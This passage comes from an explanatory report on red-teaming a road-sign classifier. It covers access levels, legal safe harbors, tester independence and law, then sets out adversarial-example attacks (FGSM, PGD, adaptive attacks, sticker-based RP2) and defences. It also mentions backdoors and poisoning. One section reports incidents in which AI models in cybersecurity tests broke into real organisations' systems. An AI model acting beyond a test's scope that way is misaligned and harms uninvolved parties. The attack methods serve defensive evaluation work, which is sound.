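- the tester comes across personal data that she didn't need to see, which could easily happen with street photographs full of faces and number plates;
- a test on a moving car puts someone at risk;
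- either side asks for a halt.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives a workable rule for testers who come across personal data: stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete all copies. Someone at the supplier with authority to halt the work has to be reachable whenever the tester is attacking the system.

### How much access to give

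Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and lets the tester see some of the model's internals, such as the score for each class. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own earlier tests.

| Access | What the tester can show | What she can't show |
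|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An attack works on the product as an outsider meets it | That a better attack would fail, or why this one worked |
| Grey-box | How close a failed attack came, if she sees the scores | In most cases, which part of the model is at fault |
| White-box | How the model stands up to a very well-informed attacker, and sometimes signs of hidden behaviour | That a vandal could do the same, or how bad data got in |
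| Outside-the-box | Whether corrupted photographs could get past the supplier's checks | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also query it |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter, which is an unreliable way to find adversarial inputs and backdoors. If a small yellow square on a stop sign triggers a backdoor, the tester will find it only if she happens to try yellow squares. She can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. A developer who knows her test cases in advance could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

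White-box attacks are also much cheaper to run. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. If a grey-box tester wants to know how the score *s* for "speed limit" responds to the *i*-th number, she can change that number by a small amount *h* and compare:

∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*s*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *s*(*x*)] / *h*

Here *e*ᵢ marks the single number she changed. She needs 12,289 queries to work out one small adjustment to the image, one for the original and one for each change. With the model file, she gets all 12,288 values from one calculation. Some methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues regard many black-box and grey-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. A supplier that withholds the file therefore makes its tester spend paid hours on queries, while a real attacker may have months.

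*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that this access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the model's internal structure, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves, but that holds only if the tester queries the real product. If the supplier gives her an interface that skips the camera's image processing, she is testing a system that no car uses.

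The two papers are compatible, since a minimum level of access can still be too little for some purposes. Black-box access is enough to find out whether one set of stickers fools the product. The poisoning test needs more than the model file, because in the classification by Casper and colleagues, only outside-the-box access lets testers evaluate the data.

Developers may withhold further access because a leak could expose trade secrets and, with some models, help people misuse them. Casper and colleagues accept that the risk is real but suggest ways to reduce it. A developer can let the tester run white-box calculations through a remote interface that doesn't release the model's parameters. It can give her a mock model on which to develop tests, which the developer then runs on the real one. Or it can have her work in a secure room on its premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency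 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. In each case, the tester would sign confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors.

These safeguards are incomplete. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to design a remote interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, and that some harmless-looking outputs could let a tester reconstruct the model's parameters. They also suggest that a developer's own staff may be a greater leak risk than testers, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. The supplier has an even weaker case for secrecy, because every car it has helped to equip contains a copy of the model.

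A sensible arrangement would be to give the tester the model file and the data records in a secure room, then have her repeat her best attacks through the camera alone. This would show how much damage is possible with full access and whether the vandal could cause it with only the camera. Her report has to state which access she had for each result. Casper and colleagues consider this necessary for interpreting any audit, because failing to find a successful attack means much less if the tester could only submit photographs.

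### Permission, with and without a contract

A hired tester's permission comes from her contract, which should name the systems she may attack, the methods, the dates and the people taking part. Without permission she could face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues explain that in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get round technical protection on copyrighted work. The supplier can promise not to sue only on its own behalf, so a carmaker or cloud company whose machines the tester also touches has to give its own permission.

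The contract should also set the terms for disclosing flaws. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers usually keep a reported flaw confidential for 90 days. If the supplier can block publication permanently, a carmaker may hear only about the tests that went well.

Many researchers test AI systems without a contract. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading generative AI developers prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. They knew of accounts being suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies promised outside testers legal protection, but mostly for work on ordinary security flaws, such as those that let someone into another person's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

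Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and would offer an independent review of applications and a way to appeal. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers, so that their access didn't depend on being on good terms with the company.

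One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what someone did, judged afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it. Judging afterwards works better for lawsuits than for accounts, because a company has to decide about a suspicious account while the activity is going on. They accept that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty with the technical half of their proposal.

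They also acknowledge that their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone scared off by the legal risk. A company's promise protects only against civil claims by that company. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges, although the US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to them.

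In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Researchers had also petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 to study bias in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress declined to grant it in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office.

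Someone testing the sign reader in her own car has no account to lose. But if she wants more than black-box access, she may have to bypass the software's protection, and then Section 1201 matters to her too.

### When the developer pays

The supplier chooses the tester, pays her and may hire her again, so she has a reason to be lenient. Longpre and colleagues say conflicts of interest are well known where companies select their own auditors. Financial auditing has the same problem, and Casper and colleagues point to the American response, in which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules for auditors' independence, a public board sets common standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission helps with enforcement. AI testing had no widely adopted norms when they wrote in January 2024.

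*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, on 27 July 2026. Microsoft's AI Red Team has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft says the gifts come with no conditions because it doesn't want to steer the research towards its product requirements. The team is also building a network of outside specialists who can join its red-team work where its own staff lack expertise, for instance in a particular language or class of attack.

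Gifts without conditions remove one source of pressure, since a laboratory gets paid whatever it finds. The sums may also be small; NYU (2026) put the gift to its Alignment Research Group at $25,000. But Microsoft still picks the recipients, and a laboratory that hopes for a second gift may keep that in mind when it publishes. The specialists in the other half of EXTRA are closer to ordinary contractors, and the announcement gives no rules on their pay, access or right to publish. Microsoft makes a good case that outsiders know things its own team doesn't, but that knowledge doesn't make them independent.

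Governments can take the choice of tester away from the developer. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their most advanced models before release. The agreements concern national security and large-scale risks to the public, so they are little help to a company that makes sign readers. That company can at least pay a fixed fee whatever the result, let the carmaker approve the tester, and give the tester the right to publish after the agreed delay.

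### Keeping a test within its limits

In 2026 several security tests of AI models reached organisations that had never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The company's models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed practice network. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment, the network was open to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in a test built by that partner. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. These figures come from Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during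 cyber tests* (2026) also attributes its account of the first three incidents to the company.

Rules of engagement need to specify who checks that the test environment is closed, and when. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, put the limits in writing, monitor each run as it happens and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

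Testers of a sign reader still need these rules, even though the sign reader can't access the internet by itself. If the private copy of the training pipeline has a forgotten connection to the real one, poisoned photographs could end up in software that the supplier ships to customers. The rules also matter if the tester uses an AI agent to automate her attacks.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the technical solutions for high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 15 doesn't mention red teams, so a company could try to comply with data checks and monitoring alone, although it would struggle to show that they work if nobody had tested them with an attack. A compliance checklist from the German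 research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, does ask for recorded reports of robustness tests, but it is only one interpretation of the law.

The Act also doesn't specify how robust a system has to be, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research to help people write the technical standards. Without such standards, a supplier and a regulator could disagree over whether a 5% attack success rate is acceptable.

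Companies also have longer to prepare, because the EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, doesn't apply Article 15 directly to AI covered by vehicle-approval rules, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it makes further rules in that field. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, so it doesn't cover a sign reader.

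American rules require less of this kind of testing. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but as Casper and colleagues note, an auditor can do these without attacking the tool. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe tests for poisoning or adversarial examples. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't oblige a company to commission a test. A carmaker that wants its traffic-sign reader tested with stickers and poisoned photographs can specify those tests, and the tester's access, in its purchase contract with the supplier.

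## Testing a model with altered digital inputs

The supplier first tests the model by altering digital photographs of stop signs on a computer. A vandal can't edit the image file inside a passing car, and an attack using a printed sign or stickers has to work when a camera photographs it. But the digital test is inexpensive and repeatable, and it shows how small a change can make the model misclassify a sign.

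### What counts as an adversarial example

Anyone can change a model's answer by swapping the whole picture for another one, so the definition has to limit the change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the standard form. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer for an image *x*, and let *y* be the correct label. An altered image *x*′ is an adversarial example if

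‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong answer *t*, so the second condition becomes *f*(*x*′) = *t*. The supplier fears that the model will mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, so its test is targeted.

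Testers most often measure the change by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a common bound, 8/255, lets the tester raise or lower every value by up to eight. People can hardly see such a change. The ℓ2 norm instead combines all the changes into one distance, so it permits a bigger change in a few places if the rest of the image stays the same.

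Either bound is only a rough substitute for "a person would still see the same sign". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under a bound of 0.7, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Any bound above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could really have achieved that figure. A bound can also be too strict. Tilting a photograph by two degrees changes many pixel values by more than eight, though nobody would mistake the sign.

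### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". The image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and one photograph scores 0.9.

The tester may change each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. Where the weight is positive she lowers the input, and where it is negative she raises it, so every change pushes the score down. One change moves the score by only about 0.0003. All of them together move it by

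ε × average weight × number of inputs = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The score falls from 0.9 to about −0.06, and the answer changes from "stop" to "speed limit". (The sum assumes that no input is already so close to black or white that it can't move the full distance.)

The direction of the changes matters more than their size. If the tester had raised or lowered each input at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and with weights all of the same size, the score would typically have moved by less than 0.02. This is why a model can cope with rain, blur and camera noise but still fail against a much fainter, calculated pattern. A 64 by 64 image has four times as many inputs, so the score could move by nearly 3.9 if the average weight stayed the same.

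Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the classifier raised the error rate to 99%.

They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. That claim is less certain, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that they were less linear in that direction than in random ones. The worked example therefore explains why a large number of inputs is dangerous, but it does not fully explain how a neural network fails.

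### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so the tester uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss smaller, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one move:

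1. Feed the image and its correct label to the model and compute the loss *L*.
2. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient, which gives, for each input, how fast the loss would rise if that input rose.
3. Keep only the sign of each value, plus or minus.
4. Move every input by the full bound in the direction of its sign.

The altered input is *x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)). For a linear classifier, this is exactly the attack in the worked example. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

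The gradient is accurate only close to the image where the tester computed it. If the loss curves, one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any value outside the bound to the nearest value the bound allows. Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and the bound is eight, so it may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it has reached 127 and the next step adds two, the projection sets it to 128. The attack usually starts from a random point within the bound, and the tester can restart it from other random points and keep the best result.

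For a targeted attack, she computes the loss for the wrong label she wants and moves the image to make that loss smaller.

The number of steps and restarts changes the result a good deal. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with a bound of eight. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% with the one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% with 20 steps. Using only the one-step attack would have overstated robust accuracy by about ten points compared with the 20-step result.

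Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a version of it at 44.04% accuracy under a much more varied set of attacks. But the conjecture assumes that the gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, and some defences prevent this.

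### Attacking without the model file

If the product returns scores, a tester without the model file can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. With 3,072 inputs, a 20-step attack takes 61,460 queries for one photograph and about 31 million for 500. Methods that change many inputs at random in each query can need far fewer. If the product returns only its final answer, she can use a decision-based attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong.

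She can instead use a transfer attack, in which she trains a surrogate model on similar data, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting images to the real product. This can work because models trained for the same task on similar data often respond similarly to an image, so a change that raises one model's loss tends to raise the other's. Mądry and colleagues found that as networks got larger, the gradients of two models became less alike and transferred attacks became less effective.

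| Method | What the tester needs | Queries to the product | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The model file | None | High, unless the defence makes the gradients useless |
| Score-based attack | The score for each class | Thousands per step if she changes one input at a time | Can match or beat PGD |
| Decision-based attack | Only the final answer | Many, because each answer carries little information | Can match PGD if she runs it until it stops improving |
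| Transfer | A surrogate and similar training data | One for each finished image | Often low, and very dependent on the surrogate |

The choice of surrogate greatly affected how well attacks worked in Mądry and colleagues' tests on their hardened CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%. Attacking it directly with seven steps of PGD reduced this to 50.0%. Images built on a separately trained copy, hardened in the same way, reduced it to 64.2%, and images built on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%.

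Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can't disprove a claim of 45% robust accuracy, because they would leave more than 45% of the images correctly classified even if the claim were false. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the product is robust.

### Weak attacks that make defences look strong

The most common error in these tests is to credit the defence when an attack fails because of its own flaws. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which deny the attacker a useful direction to follow but do not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye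 and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the bounds the defenders had chosen.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. The defence's inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the model's answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

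Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so that an attacker could not know which version the model would see. Its inventors dismissed an attack over many random versions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of versions at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

They also list five signs that an attack is failing for its own reasons:

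- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- the attack doesn't reach 100% success even with no limit on the change;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger bound doesn't lead to more successes.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign from the start. Adversarial images transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%.

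The list can reveal a bad test, but passing all five checks doesn't prove that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that such a defence can pass every check even when its apparent strength comes from obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

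### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and, without needing new techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published claim. They thought the original evaluations had failed because researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

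One of the 13, *k*-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. The loss then jumps with the slightest change to the image, and the gradient at a single point is almost meaningless. The inventors had run PGD for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the gradient at each of 100 steps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. That takes two million evaluations of the model for each image, which is feasible for a tester with the model file but probably not for one with a rate-limited interface.

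Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the model's scores shifted too much. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard PGD produces images that the model classifies with abnormally high confidence, which makes them easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Once they also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

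*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) broke human-designed attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the best combination against each of 24 defences. For ten of them, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard automatic test, and for the rest it did about as well or better. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" may therefore be too strong. The parts still came from people who had studied earlier defences, however, so the program may miss new kinds of weakness.

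AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which is black-box. Including a black-box attack is useful because it may still succeed against a defence that spoils gradients. The fixed settings stop testers from choosing a weak attack, by accident or on purpose.

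But defenders can design around a fixed test. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add extra "dummy" classes to the model. AutoAttack searches only for an input that makes some other class score higher than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to raise. It counts that harmless result as a success and stops without searching for a harmful one. According to the paper, AutoAttack therefore severely overestimates the defence's strength.

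The same mistake has turned up outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied defences meant to stop attackers reconstructing a model's private training data, and found that attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more data than the standard fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that evaluation of language model defences is in a worse state than adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier, because most developers don't test against strong adaptive attacks.

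The supplier of a sign reader can sensibly start with AutoAttack. If the model fails, no further attack is needed to show that it is vulnerable. If it passes, the tester should spend much of her remaining time studying how the defence works and building an attack against it. A supplier that pays only for the automatic test may get a pass that reflects the test's limits more than the model's robustness.

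### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence that has survived repeated adaptive attack is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

min over θ of 𝔼[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the bound, that makes the loss largest for the current weights θ. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average of that largest loss over the training data. In practice, PGD does the inner part for each batch of images before the program updates the weights.

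If the attack used in training is weak, the model learns to resist only that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against the one-step method and reduced its error rate on one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way showed no resistance to PGD when the bounds on changes to the input were large.

Adversarial training is slower than normal training because, with seven PGD steps per image, each update needs roughly eight gradient calculations instead of one. It also needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks this way, the networks assigned every image to the same class. Adversarial training also lowered their large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. A carmaker might reasonably question whether resisting an attack that may never come is worth having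 a sign reader that makes more mistakes in everyday use.

That cost has since come down. On 2 April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 included these models:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First place | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top-ranked model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only about one point below that of the ordinary model in the table, though Bartoldson and colleagues put the best accuracy of any model on such images at close to 100%. They trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has 60,000. Few suppliers of sign readers could match that, and the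 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images.

Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and the best model for it on RobustBench on 3 April 2026 had 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. Neither figure can be used to predict how well a particular sign reader would do, because sign readers work with larger images and different classes.

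The leaderboard also shows why adaptive attacks matter. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit such attacks, especially where AutoAttack's own checks suggest that it has overestimated a model's robustness. One add-on, MeanSparse, seemed to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the add-on reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the model without it. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after testers added adversarial images transferred from the model it was based on.

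Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. Athalye and colleagues note that training with ℓ∞ changes gives only limited robustness under other measures, so a high score at 8/255 is little evidence of how a model will handle a bright sticker that covers a twentieth of the sign. Certified defences guarantee mathematically that no change within a certain size will alter the model's answer, but they lower accuracy. One provable model on RobustBench, a small network from 2020, gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right, with a guarantee for 32.24%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that a widely used method of certification typically covers only changes too small for people to notice, and that no existing defence is at once provable, strong in practice and scalable.

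### What the tester must record

A robustness figure means little without the settings behind it. Athalye and colleagues offer a model of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. The tester's record needs somewhat more than that:

- the bound, how she measured it, and the results at several larger bounds, ending with one at which the attack always succeeds;
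- the attack, the software and its version, and any changes she made to suit the defence;
- the number and size of the steps and the number of random restarts;
- whether the aim was targeted, and if so at which wrong answer;
- her access to the model and, for a transfer attack, how she trained the surrogate.

The choice of software matters because two programs that offer the same attack may differ in strength. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame unreliable results on unverified code, mismatched models and uneven computing budgets in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They built a benchmark that ranks attack programs under equal conditions.

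There is no correct number of steps to put in the contract. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, continuing until the attack stopped improving. They object to a low cap on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that only makes the attack ten times slower hasn't made the model more robust. The tester can show that she ran enough steps by doubling the number and reporting that the result hardly changed.

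Untargeted attacks are harder to withstand than targeted ones, so a supplier that wants to claim general robustness should test against them. But some untargeted successes hardly matter, such as making the model read a 50 km/h sign as 40. This supplier fears that the model will read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, so the tester should report the targeted success rate for that confusion alongside the untargeted rate.

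She also has to say how she combined the results of several attacks. A real attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given sign, so a photograph is vulnerable if any of the attacks fools the model. Suppose one attack fools the model on photographs 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on photographs 4 to 8. Eight photographs are vulnerable, so the robust accuracy is 20%. A careless report would give 50%, which is the accuracy under either attack alone.

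The choice of images can also shift the figure. Robust accuracy counts an image that the model misclassified before any attack as a failure, while an attack success rate may leave it out. The top model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The attacks changed about 21% of its initially correct answers, and the other failures were images it had misclassified before the attack.

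## Testing road-sign recognition with physical adversarial examples

In the supplier's next test, the tester puts stickers on real signs and photographs them as a car's camera would. She can no longer set each pixel because she can change only the face of the sign, and the light, lens and sensor also affect the image that reaches the model.

### Why a digital attack fails when printed

In an altered photograph from the digital test, no colour value differs from the original by more than eight steps out of 255. If a tester prints the photograph at the size of a real sign and drives towards it, the software will probably read the sign correctly.

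Distance is a major reason adversarial patterns fail on real road signs. If a tester calculated the pattern for a sign 64 pixels wide and the sign now fills only 16, the camera merges each block of 16 neighbouring values into one, and most of the small rises and falls cancel out. A change of angle squeezes the pattern from one side. Sunlight, shade, rain and dirt on the lens shift all the colours at once. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that a camera may not register very faint changes at all. A digital attack usually also alters the background of the picture, such as the sky behind the sign, which a tester can't change with stickers.

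Ink is another limit, because a printer can't produce every colour a screen can show, and those it does produce differ from the file. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, measured the difference by printing 50 colours and comparing the values in the file with those their camera recorded. They then fitted a simple conversion for red, green and blue, which a tester of road signs could do in an afternoon.

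One attack altered the camera lens instead of the object. A small opaque dot on a lens appears in the image as a blurred, translucent patch, so the attack could not use fine detail. On real video, it still produced the intended wrong label 52% of the time, averaged over five pairs of objects and labels. The attacker needs access to the car's camera, which a mechanic would have but a roadside vandal would not.

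### The Robust Physical Perturbations objective

Eykholt and colleagues designed a method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, that takes these obstacles into account while it calculates the stickers. It starts from an ordinary targeted attack on one image *x*:

minimise over δ:  λ‖δ‖ₚ + *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*\*)

Here δ is the change to the image, *y*\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and *J* is the loss, which is small when the model gives that label. PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack from the digital test, sets a hard limit on the size of the change. RP2 instead penalises larger changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

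The stickers have to stay on the sign, so the method multiplies the perturbation δ by a mask *M*, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a mask with two bars covering 200 pixels leaves the other 824 unchanged. Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack use the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few pixels. The changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable, so the researchers put the mask there and recalculated the perturbation. They also shaped some masks like graffiti, because drivers are used to seeing graffiti and ignore it.

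**The printability score.** Let *R* be the set of colours in the sticker and *P* the set of colours the printer can produce. The score is

NPS = Σ (over *p̂* in *R*) Π (over *p*′ in *P*) |*p̂* − *p*′|

For each colour in the sticker, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one distance is zero and so is the product. For a printer that can make only black (0) and white (1), black scores 0 × 1 = 0 and mid-grey scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the calculation moves away from grey.

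**The average over viewing conditions.** A sticker that works only from straight ahead is of little use to the vandal. RP2 therefore uses a whole collection of images *xᵢ* of the sign and averages the loss over them. Some are real photographs from different distances and angles and in different light. Others are copies that a program has cropped, brightened or distorted. For each image, a function *Tᵢ* turns and scales the sticker to match the sign. The full objective is

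minimise over δ:  λ‖*M*·δ‖ₚ + NPS + 𝔼ᵢ[ *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·δ)), *y*\*) ]

Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from the front and 3.0 from the side, which averages 1.55. Another has a loss of 0.8 from both. The method selects the second pattern because its average loss is lower, although it is worse from the front.

Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because purely synthetic changes can miss physical effects. However, the average covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. It can also be low for a pattern that fails completely at one distance, and in some cars one such failure is enough to defeat the attack.

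### Stickers in the laboratory and from a moving car

Physical attacks had no standard test, so Eykholt and colleagues proposed one with two stages. In the laboratory stage they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the field stage they fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove past it at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame.

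They counted a success only if the model read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

| Model | Change to the stop sign | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
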